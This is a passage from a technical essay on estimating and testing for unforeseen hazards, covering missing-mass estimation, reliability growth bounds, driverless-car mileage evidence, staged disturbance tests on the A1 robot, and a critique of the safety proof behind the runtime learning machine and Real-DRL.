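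*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 500 surprises means a typical error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The true figure could easily be 9 or 15 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Small values are harder to estimate. If the log had no singletons, the estimate would be zero, although the missing mass might well be half a per cent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably estimate the missing mass to within a small relative error, even with unlimited data. This is a problem for safety engineers, who need to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

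The 12 per cent is also only a total. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that results on missing mass do not give the probability of any single unseen outcome. The 12 per cent could come from a few fairly common causes that are absent from the log by chance, or from ten thousand rare ones. The estimate also counts every surprise equally, whether the robot stops for a balloon or runs over a person's foot.

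The result also depends on how the engineers sort the log. If they file oil, ice and wet leaves under "slippery ground", they add no singletons, but if they list the three causes separately, each may add one. A team that wants a low figure can get it by merging categories. One fair rule is to put two surprises in the same category only if the same repair would have prevented both. Someone also has to diagnose each surprise correctly, because if an engineer blames a worn foot for a fall on ice, the log will not gain a new kind of event.

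### A reserve for "something else"

Philosophers have approached the same problem through Bayesian reasoning, in which a person assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. The person can allow for an incomplete list by adding a *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the others is true.

The catch-all is easy to add, but its probability is hard to revise. Suppose a robot has broken down, and its engineers assign a probability of 0.6 to a wet floor, 0.3 to a flat battery and 0.1 to something else. They then see in the log that the robot slid sideways before it broke down. To revise these probabilities, they need to know how likely a sideways slide is under each hypothesis. They might say 0.2 for a wet floor and 0.05 for a flat battery, but for "something else" any value from 0 to 1 is possible. Depending on the value they choose, the revised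 probability of the catch-all is anywhere from 0 to 0.43.

Zabell (1992) asks in *Predicting the Unpredictable* how anyone can rationally assign probability to something whose existence they do not suspect. Zabell's example is a traveller in a new country who expects to see crows and comes across a giant panda.

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for estimating the chance of seeing something new. If people know t kinds at the start and then make N observations, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is 1/(N + t + 1). Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains one black ball and one ball for each known kind, each of a different colour. Someone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and someone who draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour. The urn gains one ball at each draw but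 always has only one black ball, so new colours become rarer.

With 500 surprises and ten hazards known at the start, De Morgan's rule gives something new a probability of 1/511, or 0.2 per cent. The Good–Turing estimate was much higher, at 12 per cent, because it depends on how many kinds occurred only once, which De Morgan's rule does not use. Zabell also describes a version in which the black ball has an adjustable weight θ. With no kinds known at the start, the probability of something new is then θ/(N + θ), which is 12 per cent when θ is 68. An urn with that weight would produce about 60 singletons in 500 draws on average, so the two methods agree if the engineers choose θ to fit their log. De Morgan's weight of 1 would fit a log with about one singleton.

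Zabell justifies such rules by arguing that people can have beliefs about novelty without having beliefs about particular novelties. The traveller cannot give a probability to pandas beforehand, but can have a view on how common the most common species will be, the second most common, and so on. If the order of the sightings carries no information, such a view is enough to give a probability that the next animal will belong to a new species. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* builds this into a theory of decisions and connects it with Karni and Vierø's rule for lists that grow.

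This answers the objection that a reserve for "something else" must be arbitrary, but it does not help the engineers with the sideways slide, because they would still need to know what unknown causes tend to look like. Attempts to describe what the reserve covers tend to produce another list of foreseeable events. Okashah and Goldwater (1994), in *Unknown unknowns*, describe a way of adding unanticipated events to a simulation, but a factory manager could name all three of their examples in advance: a forklift hitting a pedestrian, a strike at a supplier and a natural disaster at a factory.

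### Faults that have not shown themselves

Some surprises come from faults that are already in the system but have not yet caused a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* gives an upper limit on the failure rate to expect from such faults, even when nobody knows the rate for any individual fault.

Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and that engineers repair it after the first failure. The chance that the fault is still there after T hours is e^(−rT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is r·e^(−rT). After 10,000 hours, a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 hours on average has almost certainly been repaired, and its expected contribution is less than 0.01 failures per 100,000 hours. A fault that causes one failure per million hours is probably still there, but contributes only 0.1. The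 contribution is largest at r = 1/T, where its derivative with respect to r, (1 − rT)·e^(−rT), is zero. This maximum is 1/(eT), or 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours when T is 10,000.

The 3.7 is an average that includes cases in which the fault appeared and the engineers removed it, so it does not limit the rate of a particular fault known to remain. If the only evidence is 10,000 hours without a failure, the rule of three allows up to 30 failures per 100,000 hours, about eight times as many.

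For N faults the limit is N/(eT). With 20 faults and 10,000 hours, that is 74 failures per 100,000 hours, or one every 1,360 hours. Doubling the operating time halves the limit. Bishop (2002) derives an equivalent limit for separate tests instead of continuous operation. A later extension by Bishop and Bloomfield, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, considers programs that probably have no faults. Such programs can have a high probability of running without failure for any further period.

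Like the other two results, the limit covers how often failures happen but not what they will be or how much harm they will do. It also requires an estimate of N, a stable pattern of use, and repairs that work and leave the other faults unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield tested it on several sets of records. In an experiment with three versions of a program that had 31 faults between them, most times between failures were longer than the minimum implied by the limit. The one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. In a telephone exchange system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped after heavy use, apparently when the operators installed the system at new sites.

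Learned components fit these assumptions poorly. It is unclear what would count as one fault in a network with 44,000 adjustable numbers, and retraining the network to correct one response can change others. The repair may also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo's driverless cars learn to stop for school buses.

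### Heavy tails

Bishop and Bloomfield mention an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many faults, each infinitely unlikely to cause a failure. Repairing faults as they are found then leaves the failure rate unchanged. Koopman (2018) argues that road traffic may come close to this case.

In Koopman's example, two cars have each driven a billion test miles, with an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. One car is subject to 100 kinds of surprise and the other to 100,000, all equally likely. The table gives Koopman's figures and what the formulas above imply for them.

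| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | About 0% | About 99% |
| Worst-case limit after repairs: one surprise per | 27 million miles | 27,000 miles |
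| Actual rate after repairs: one surprise per | 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

The two cars have the same overall accident rate before the repairs, but they can be distinguished by their number of singletons. The worst-case limit is valid for the second car but useless, because it allows far more surprises than the car had before the repairs.

The second car illustrates a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure as it occurs. In a later article, Koopman compares training data to a million lottery tickets, which would probably include about one $50,000 prize but no grand prize.

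In the 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. The later article makes the claim more firmly, arguing that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. A developer could test this by checking whether the share of singletons in its own logs falls as mileage increases. The example also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If engineers make a car slow down whenever its sensors disagree, that change might deal with thousands of kinds, including many that nobody has seen. The number of kinds may therefore matter less than how many of them share a remedy.

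### The first ice and the second city

All three results estimate the future from the past, so they need a stationary process. Under the definition's conditions on timing and distribution, engineers cannot count on having one, at least for unknown unknowns.

Suppose that the company with 500 logged surprises had recently moved some of its robots to a second city. The first 450 surprises, including 20 of the singletons, came from the old city, and the last 50, including the other 40 singletons, came from the new one. The Good–Turing estimate is about 4 per cent for the old city and 80 per cent for the new one, so the overall estimate of 12 per cent is too high for the first and too low for the second. The engineers can calculate the separate estimates because they know where each surprise happened. Before the move, they would have had only the old city's estimate, and they could not have predicted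 the new city's from it.

The rule of three limits the estimated rate of an event only under the conditions that were tested. Suppose a fleet drove a million kilometres without incident, all on dry ground. It drove no kilometres on ice, so n is zero for ice and 3/n sets no limit on the rate of incidents there.

Bishop and Bloomfield reach the same conclusion about their own formula. When a program enters a new mode of use, the time that counts towards the limit is effectively zero, and the failure rate can jump. They expect the limit to hold again in the long run, after the program has been through all its modes. That expectation is reasonable for modes that recur, such as winter, but not for a change that happens only once.

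Engineers can correct for a change they know about. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust an upper limit on the probability of failure when a system meets different kinds of demand in different proportions from those in its tests. This would help a company that had tested its robots a little on ice and now expected much more of it. It would not help with conditions the company had never tested, let alone ones it had never thought of. The National Academies see a similar weakness in the theory of machine learning, which traditionally assumes a single stationary distribution.

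These estimates can still be useful. A warehouse robot may work in much the same conditions for years, which lets its engineers estimate how often new kinds of trouble will occur overall. The definition allows for such an estimate if its condition on distribution applies only to the particular forms an unknown event may take. But if it means that nobody can ever estimate the overall frequency, it goes too far.

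### Mileage evidence for driverless cars

Developers of self-driving cars have the largest records to which these methods apply. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover hundreds of millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries (summarised in Clamann, 2018). This would have taken existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

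Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 3 instead of 58. Three of its five areas had no such crashes, so the rule of three applies directly to them. The table compares the resulting limits with Waymo's figures for human drivers.

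| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit, serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes there than people do. In Atlanta, the cars have a perfect record, but their true rate could still be worse than that of human drivers. Austin is borderline. Under a stricter convention, which leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of error above the limit instead of 5 per cent, the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7 and Austin's limit becomes 0.175, just above the human figure.

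Deaths are much rarer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes in federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in those years, so the rule of three allows up to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Koopman puts the American rate at roughly one car-crash death per 100 million miles. The record was therefore too short to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars since then, none apparently Waymo's fault. With so few cases, any estimate depends heavily on whether one counts every fatal crash or only those the car caused.

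Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those incidents, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city: 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Even if chance explains part of the spread, a developer cannot assume that its average will hold in the next city. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

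Waymo says its service areas have no appreciable snowfall, so snow is missing from both its own data and the human figures. The company has since introduced a taxi better equipped for snowy roads, but the 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about driving in snow. An extra hour of service can also bring new conditions. When Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 p.m., Elon Musk said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark.

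Waymo uses a safety case, not its mileage, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and treats the crash statistics as a check afterward. This makes sense because the company has to decide about a new city or software version before it has any driverless miles with either.

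## Whether an unknown unknown can be staged in an experiment

Engineers who want to know how a robot copes with surprises cannot wait years for enough of them to happen, but they can stage some. Whoever plans an event, however, knows about it in advance, decides when it happens and can repeat it to collect data. By the four conditions, a staged event is therefore not an unknown unknown, at least for the people who planned it.

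The usual reply is that the event only has to be new to the learned component, just as an exam can be a fair test of students even though the teacher knows the questions. Zhu and colleagues define unknown unknowns relative to the learner, and Cao and colleagues apply the same standard to their staged events.

Such tests are worth running because a controller will eventually face something that was missing from its training, and leaving kicks out of the training is an easy way to imitate that. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider it infeasible in sufficiently complex environments to define every bad outcome and program a machine to avoid them all. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, think it generally impossible to anticipate every situation that an autonomous system will meet.

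The comparison with an exam fails because the engineers know the test and also build the system being tested. If the robot falls when first kicked, they can adjust the backup controller and kick it again. After a few rounds, the whole system may be well adapted to kicks, although the network never trained on one.

The engineers also set the pass mark. Cao and colleagues allowed the A1's forward speed to differ from the command by up to 0.3 metres per second. Mao and colleagues list the same robot, commanded speed and staged events, but allow 0.6. Suppose a football weighing 0.43 kilograms hits the robot from behind at 10 metres per second and stops. The A1 weighs roughly 12 kilograms, so if its legs had no time to respond, it would speed up by about 0.36 metres per second, which exceeds the first limit but not the second.

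### Kicks, weights and a computer fault

Cao and colleagues staged five events on the real A1:

- random disturbances, which a program adds to the learned controller's commands;
- a payload of about 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms), which drops suddenly onto the robot's back;
- a sudden kick from a person;
- a sudden push from the side;
- a denial-of-service fault, in which part of the robot's computer system fails to respond in time.

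They combined these in three ways: the random disturbances with the payload, with the side push, and with both the computer fault and the kick. Mao and colleagues used the same combinations. All three include the random disturbances, and the computer fault occurs only with a kick, so the tests cannot show how the robot handles each event alone.

The side push is an odd test of the stated safety limits because, for the A1, both papers limit only forward speed and body height. A robot that slid a metre sideways within those limits would still count as safe, even though such a slide could take it off a kerb.

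In one of the simulated tests, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Cao and colleagues trained it with random forces and varying friction, then staged an unknown unknown by disturbing its commands, which are forces on the cart. If those random forces also acted on the cart, training had already included this kind of event, perhaps with different sizes and probabilities.

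The same experiment had friction outside the range used in training, which Cao and colleagues count as a sim-to-real gap. In their own cart-and-pole test, Mao and colleagues classify random disturbances in friction as unknown unknowns. Whether a change in friction is called an unknown unknown seems to depend partly on how the experimenters generate it.

Cao and colleagues put the simulated Go2 robot on uneven and icy ground, kicked it, and added random errors to its sensor readings. Someone had to enter the slipperiness of the ice as a number. Events that the programmers did not foresee can still happen in a simulator, such as a foot getting wedged between two stones, but the programmers did not stage those events.

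### A random distribution for the disturbances

Most of the staged events are physical, but Cao and colleagues define the random disturbances mathematically. They use what they call a *randomised Beta distribution*, which they offer as a model of one type of unknown unknown.

An ordinary Beta distribution describes a quantity d that always lies between two limits, a and c. Its density, which is high where values are likely and low where they are rare, is

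f(d) = K · (d − a)^(α−1) · (c − d)^(β−1)

Here α and β are positive numbers that set the shape of the curve, and K is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If α and β are both 1, every value between the limits is equally likely. If both are 11, the curve is a hump in the middle, and if both are 0.15, most values lie close to one limit or the other. With α = 5 and β = 1, high values are the most likely. (Both papers print α − 1 as the second exponent as well. This must be a slip, because with limits of 0 and 1, α = 1 and β = 3, the total probability would then be 3.)

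In the randomised version, the program draws new values of α and β at every time step and then draws the disturbance from the curve they define. One step's disturbance may come from a flat curve and the next from a steep one.

Cao and colleagues argue that this captures two characteristics of unknown unknowns, "unavailable model" and "unforeseen". The curve could resemble a uniform, exponential or truncated Gaussian distribution, or some combination, and nobody knows which applies at a given step. They conclude that neither the timing nor the distribution is predictable.

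They keep the disturbance between fixed limits because they think that unbounded unknowns, such as earthquakes, generally have no probabilistic solution. This reason is doubtful, because Gaussian noise, their own example of a known unknown, has no upper limit either, and engineers routinely calculate with it. When a disturbance is unbounded, engineers can't be certain of preventing failure, because some push will always be too strong for the motors. They can only try to make failure improbable, so they need probabilities even more than they do for bounded disturbances.

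### Why the disturbances can be learned

Random parameters do not make the outcome's distribution unknowable, and the argument for the randomised Beta distribution does not account for this. Suppose someone picks one of two loaded dice at random before every throw. An onlooker who never knows which die is in use can still count how often each number comes up, and those frequencies settle down as they would for a single die.

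The same happens with the disturbances if the program draws α and β independently at each step from a law that stays the same. Take limits of 0 and 1, and suppose that each step uses either α = 1 and β = 3 or α = 3 and β = 1, with equal chance. The two densities are 3(1 − x)² and 3x², so the density of the disturbance at any step is their average:

f(x) = 1.5(1 − x)² + 1.5x²

This curve is 1.5 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle, and it never changes. The first distribution has a mean of 0.25 and the second a mean of 0.75, so the overall mean is 0.5. Each has a variance of 0.0375. Each mean is 0.25 away from 0.5, which adds 0.25², or 0.0625, and brings the overall variance to 0.1.

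A team that knows this curve can make good predictions. The chance that a disturbance exceeds 0.9 is 0.271 under one distribution and 0.001 under the other, or 0.136 on average. At thirty steps a second, a 15-second run has 450 steps, so about 61 should have a disturbance above 0.9, give or take about 7. A second program could draw its numbers directly from the averaged curve, without any α or β, and no amount of data would distinguish its output from the original's.

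The team could also learn the curve without knowing how the program works. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that 10,000 independent readings are enough to estimate the share of disturbances below every level to within 1.4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Collecting them takes less than six minutes of walking. The method works for any fixed probability distribution of α and β, which matters because neither paper states the one that the experimenters used.

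The disturbance is therefore a known unknown, much like Gaussian noise with an unmeasured mean and variance. It also soon stops being new to the learned controller, which keeps learning as it walks and has experienced the disturbance 450 times by the end of its first 15-second run.

### What would justify the label

Drawing α and β less often would make the disturbance harder to handle. Suppose the program uses α = 1 and β = 3 for five minutes, then α = 3 and β = 1 for the next five. Over the ten minutes, the values have almost the same frequencies as before, but the average disturbance jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 halfway through. A controller that had learned to correct for 0.25 would then be wrong by half the range on average.

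Even this would not be enough if the changes followed a rule that the engineers could discover. For example, if the program switches curves with a probability of 1 in 9,000 at each step, the engineers can estimate that probability too, given enough switches. To meet the distribution condition, the parameters would have to drift in a way that nobody could have worked out beforehand. People who write the rule themselves cannot easily be surprised by it, so another group would have to write it and keep it secret.

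An opponent could also choose the parameters while watching the robot, setting high disturbances when it leans forward and low ones when it leans back. Past frequencies would then be a poor guide, because the opponent could change tactics at any time. But if the opponent must stay between a and c, the engineers can design for the worst disturbance in that range and ignore probabilities.

The safety proofs in both papers assume a limit on model mismatch. They hold as long as the mismatch stays within that limit, whether the disturbance comes from a Beta curve, a randomised one or an opponent.

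An unknown limit would therefore be a more serious test than an unknown shape. Suppose α and β are both 11, so that values near the limits of 0 and 1 are possible but extremely rare. The largest of 450 readings would typically be about 0.8. Engineers who saw only those readings might reasonably prepare for disturbances up to 0.9, with no data showing that larger ones could occur. Mao and colleagues concede that the assumed limit on the mismatch may not hold in natural disasters and snow squalls. In the staged tests, however, the experimenters control a and c, and neither paper gives their values for the robot.

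### The staged events and the four conditions

The table judges the events on the real robot from the experimenters' point of view.

| Event | Known in advance? | Data? | Timing predictable? | Distribution predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | Yes | As much as the program generates | Yes, every step | Yes, if the law for α and β is fixed |
| Dropped payload | Yes | Yes, by repeating the drop | Yes, they choose it | Yes, from the weight and height |
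| Kick | Yes | Yes, if they measure it | Yes, they choose it | Roughly, after enough kicks |
| Side push | Yes | Yes, if they measure it | Yes, they choose it | Roughly, after enough pushes |
| Computer fault | The fault, but not its cause | Probably little | Unclear | Apparently not |

The payload most clearly fails as an unknown unknown, because its effect can be calculated with textbook mechanics. If a 1.8-kilogram payload falls 10 centimetres (a height chosen for illustration) and stays on the robot's back, it lands at 1.4 metres per second. Before the legs respond, the robot and payload move downwards at about 0.18 metres per second. The robot then carries 15 per cent more weight until someone removes the payload.

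For the controller, the payload, the kick and the push are out-of-distribution events that arrive without warning, so they are a useful test, but they do not test unknown unknowns.

The computer fault is the best candidate for an unknown unknown, but it seems to be a known fault with an unknown cause, which is common in engineering. Cao and colleagues describe it as a real fault of the robot's platform. They do not know its cause but suggest possible ones, including delays in scheduling tasks and delayed or blocked communication. They had already considered delays a hazard, since they randomised them in the simulator when training the comparison policies. They evidently also knew of the fault before the test, because they planned a combination that included it.

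This event also lies outside their safety proof, which assumes that the computing hardware, operating systems and sensors work correctly. The random errors in the Go2's sensor readings violate the same assumption. If a robot stays upright in these tests, that is evidence that the design tolerates more than the proof covers, but the proof does not explain why.

The tests on the real A1 may also have included surprises that nobody staged. Mao and colleagues mention noisy sensor readings and the complexity of the learned controller as inherent unknown unknowns. Sensor noise is normally a known unknown, but a real floor, real motors and a network with 44,000 parameters could produce something nobody had thought of. Such an event could count as evidence only if the experimenters noticed and recorded it.

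### Better tests for surprises

Staged tests are most convincing as tests of effects. The robot's controller responds to changes in height, speed and tilt, whatever caused them. A kick can therefore stand in for a dog, a swinging door, a gust of wind or a cause nobody has listed, as long as that cause would push the robot about as hard, in the same direction and for about as long. This is an advantage over testing against a list of named hazards.

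To use pushes as stand-ins for unknown hazards to a walking robot, experimenters have to measure the force of each push. If the robot withstands an unmeasured kick, they learn only that it withstood that kick. They could instead push it from several directions and at several points in its stride, starting gently and increasing the force until it falls. This would give them a map of the pushes that the robot can withstand. Engineers could then compare any newly discovered hazard with the map, without repeating the experiment. The map would not cover hazards that a push cannot stand in for, such as a broken leg or a sensor that reports the wrong height.

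Neither paper reports the number of runs for the three combinations on the A1, which both present in a video. If the robot passed one run with each combination, its true failure rate could still be 63 per cent, because a robot that fails that often has about a 5 per cent chance of passing three runs in a row.

A separate team could test the engineers as well as the network by choosing the events and keeping them secret until the engineers have finalized the design. The events would then be new to everyone who built the robot, but people would still have imagined them, and Quinn and colleagues found that people tend to imagine familiar problems. If the standard is what a competent team could have found out, the engineers could probably have anticipated an event that the second team thought of.

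Real events avoid this limitation. Developers can run software they completed before a surprising event on a reconstruction of that event. For example, they could test driverless-car software from November 2025 on a reconstruction of the San Francisco power cut that December. The testers would know what was coming, but the software's developers could not have prepared it for that particular power cut. A collection of such cases would show how well past designs cope with surprises their designers did not choose. It would still leave out surprises that nobody recognised or recorded, and the next surprise may be unlike any in the collection.

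## Staying safe without a model of the event

If a walking robot suddenly moves too fast, slowing it down is usually the right response, whether a kick or a gust of wind caused the change. A controller can therefore react to an event's effect on the machine's state without predicting or identifying the event. It needs a model of only the machine, but the effect must show up in the sensor readings and leave enough time and grip for a correction.

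### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois and a co-author of the runtime learning papers, described such a design in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's *Simplex* architecture runs two controllers side by side, one that performs well but is too complex to verify and another that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A switch passes on the complex controller's commands as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the machine safe.

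The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so the simple controller has to take over at least 10 metres from the wall. That distance is the same whether the complex controller has a software bug, has misread an image or has met something nobody thought of. But if the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 0.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and switching at 10 metres is far too late. The simple controller needs no model of the event, but it relies on a model of the car that assumes a certain amount of grip.

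Many later safety mechanisms also depend on a model. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys programs that check a learner's actions and replace the unsafe ones. One type, called a *shield*, treats safety as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model of it allows. The shield permits only actions after which the learner can stay safe indefinitely. This works if the model captures everything about the environment that matters for safety, so a move missing from the model can defeat the shield. A method by Fulton and Platzer instead checks whether the environment's behavior still matches the assumptions of the safety proof. If it doesn't, the safety guarantee no longer holds, but the learner can still try to return to situations that the model covers.

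Cao and colleagues object that the backup controller in recent designs based on Simplex uses one fixed model, which may be badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. They also object that the learned and backup controllers work independently, so the backup's interventions don't improve the learned controller, which may repeat its mistake.

### One rescue, step by step

Their alternative, the *runtime learning machine*, keeps the two controllers and the switch. It gives the backup controller a fresh model at each rescue and uses the rescue to teach the learned controller.

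The learned controller uses *Phy-DRL* (physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning), which Cao, Mao, Sha and Caccamo developed in 2023 and 2024. Its two main features are the linear formula and the distance-based reward described earlier for the A1. Phy-DRL has its own safety proof, but the proof holds only if the sim-to-real gap and unknown unknowns stay manageable, so the backup controller is there for cases where they do not.

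Before the robot walks, its engineers define the *safety set*, the states that it must never leave. For the A1, it allows errors of up to 0.3 metres per second in forward speed and 0.15 metres in height. Inside the safety set, the engineers choose a smaller *safety envelope*, which consists of all states with

sᵀPs ≤ 1

Here s is the list of deviations from the command and P is the table of weights from the reward. The envelope is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in ten dimensions. This shape is convenient because a reward is a single number, and sᵀPs combines all the limits into one.

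In a simplified version with only speed and height, the envelope might allow an error of 0.2 metres per second in speed alone or 0.1 metres in height alone. The number is (speed error/0.2)² + (height error/0.1)². A robot that is 0.15 metres per second too fast and 0.05 metres too low scores 0.81 and is inside the envelope. If it sinks to 0.08 metres too low at the same speed, it scores 1.20 and is outside, although both errors are still within the safety limits.

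The backup controller takes over when the number rises from 1 or below at one reading to above 1 at the next. Suppose a shove leaves the robot at the correct height but moving 0.24 metres per second too fast. The number is now 1.44, so the software saves this state as ŝ and uses it to recalculate tables A and B.

How much the fresh tables help depends on the machine. They help a lot with a pole balancing on a cart. With the masses and lengths that Mao and colleagues list for such a system, pushing the cart turns the pole about 36 per cent less when the pole leans at 0.8 radians (46 degrees) than when it is upright. A controller with a fixed model of the upright pole would overestimate the effect of each push when the pole leans. As noted earlier, recalculating changes much less for the A1.

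The backup controller then aims for a nearby state, χŝ, where χ is a number between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues set χ to 0.25 for the A1, so the controller tries to bring the robot from 0.24 to 0.06 metres per second above its commanded speed. It doesn't try to complete the mission. Around the target lies a region called the *patch*, which just reaches the state at the moment of the takeover. In this example, the patch runs from 0.12 metres per second too slow to 0.24 too fast. The command is

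a = F̂·(s − χŝ)

so it grows in proportion to the distance from the target. A program chooses the table F̂, along with a new table of weights P̂ that defines the shape of the patch, by solving a set of *linear matrix inequalities*. These conditions require certain tables of numbers to give a positive result for every possible error, and standard software can check them quickly.

Cao and colleagues put the computing time at 10 to 40 milliseconds and consider it negligible. But the robot takes a reading every 33 milliseconds, so the slowest solutions arrive after the next reading. They therefore run the solver continuously beside the controller, using the latest state, so that a recent solution is ready when the robot needs one. Mao and colleagues wrote a faster solver and timed it on four computers, including a desktop (14 milliseconds), an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, which is a small computer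 made for robots (36 milliseconds), and a Raspberry Pi 4 (150 milliseconds). In 150 milliseconds, a robot walking at 0.35 metres per second covers about 5 centimetres.

The backup controller stays in control for a fixed number of readings, the *dwell time*. If e is the distance from the target, the theorem behind the design guarantees that the squared measure eᵀP̂e shrinks at each reading to at most α times its previous value. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction, the controller needs n readings, where n is the smallest whole number for which αⁿ ≤ 0.01. With α = 0.9, as for the A1, n is 44, or about 1.5 seconds. With α = 0.99, as in the cart-and-pole test, n is 459, or 15 seconds, nearly half of a 1,000-step episode. A hundredfold drop in the squared measure is a tenfold drop in distance, so after 44 readings the robot in the example would be at most 0.018 metres per second from its target.

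Cao and colleagues set the A1's dwell time to 100 readings, or 3.3 seconds. If the dwell time were too short, the learned controller would regain control before the robot was safely inside the envelope, and the backup controller would have to intervene repeatedly. A dwell time that was too long would leave the learned controller little time to learn.

During a rescue, the software also corrects the learner's data by storing the backup controller's command in the replay buffer instead of the learned one and recalculating the reward. If the backup controller brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared where the linear formula would have braked at 0.4, the buffer records the difference, 1.1, as the action the network should have contributed. Cao and colleagues expect the network to learn safety from these entries first and then, as rescues become rare, to improve its performance by itself.

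### The theorem and its weak step

Cao and colleagues prove that, throughout a rescue, the patch lies inside the safety set, the squared error measure shrinks as promised, and every command stays within a fixed limit. For the A1, the limit on linear accelerations is 30 metres per second squared. That is about three times the acceleration of gravity and sixty times what the feet could deliver on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05, so the robot cannot always carry out a permitted command.

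The proof assumes that the solver finds tables that meet all the conditions, that the sensors, computer and mechanical parts work, and that the model mismatch is limited. The theorem does not guarantee that the solver will find such tables. Cao and colleagues found that their MATLAB solver succeeded more consistently than their Python one, but they used Python on the robot because passing data between MATLAB and Python would have caused delays.

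The paper's condition on the mismatch does not quite support the proof. The condition says that the mismatch at two states in the patch can differ by at most a tenth of the distance between them, on the weighted measure. The proof uses a stronger bound, that the mismatch itself is at most a tenth of the distance from the target. This bound follows from the condition only if the mismatch is zero at the target.

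A steady push breaks this requirement. It adds the same amount to the mismatch at every reading, regardless of state, so it meets the stated condition. But that amount is still there when the robot reaches the target, where the proof requires it to be zero.

Suppose again that only speed matters. With the A1's settings, a controller that only just meets the conditions removes about 23 per cent of the speed error at each reading if there is no mismatch. A steady push of 6 newtons on a 12-kilogram robot adds 0.017 metres per second between readings. The error stops shrinking when the controller removes as much as the push adds, which happens at 0.017/0.23, or about 0.07 metres per second from the target. The robot ends up about 0.13 metres per second too fast, which is safe but not what the theorem guarantees. With a push of 24 newtons, it would end up about 0.35 metres per second too fast,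 outside the safety set.

As printed, the switching rule triggers a rescue only if the previous reading was inside the envelope. If the robot is still outside when the dwell time ends, the switch would make things worse, because the learned controller takes over and no new rescue can start until the robot has re-entered the envelope without one.

A heavy parcel that stays on the robot's back and a constant wind both act much like a steady push. Gravity is also constant, so something else has to cancel it, presumably the lower-level software that turns commanded accelerations into forces at the feet. Even without an outside force, the mismatch at the target is often not quite zero. If the robot is sinking at 0.4 metres per second when the rescue starts, the target state still has it sinking at a quarter of that speed, so it would drift about 3 millimetres from the target by the next reading.

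### How Real-DRL changes the guarantee

Cai and colleagues kept the earlier assumption in their 2025 paper on wild environments. Mao and colleagues replaced it in Real-DRL, a later version of the system. They assume only that the weighted size of the mismatch, hᵀPh, stays below a constant κ everywhere in the patch. The mismatch can be nonzero at the target, so a small enough steady push is allowed.

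The price is a weaker promise. The squared error measure no longer shrinks towards zero but towards a floor of at most

(φ + 1)·κ / ((1 − α)·φ)

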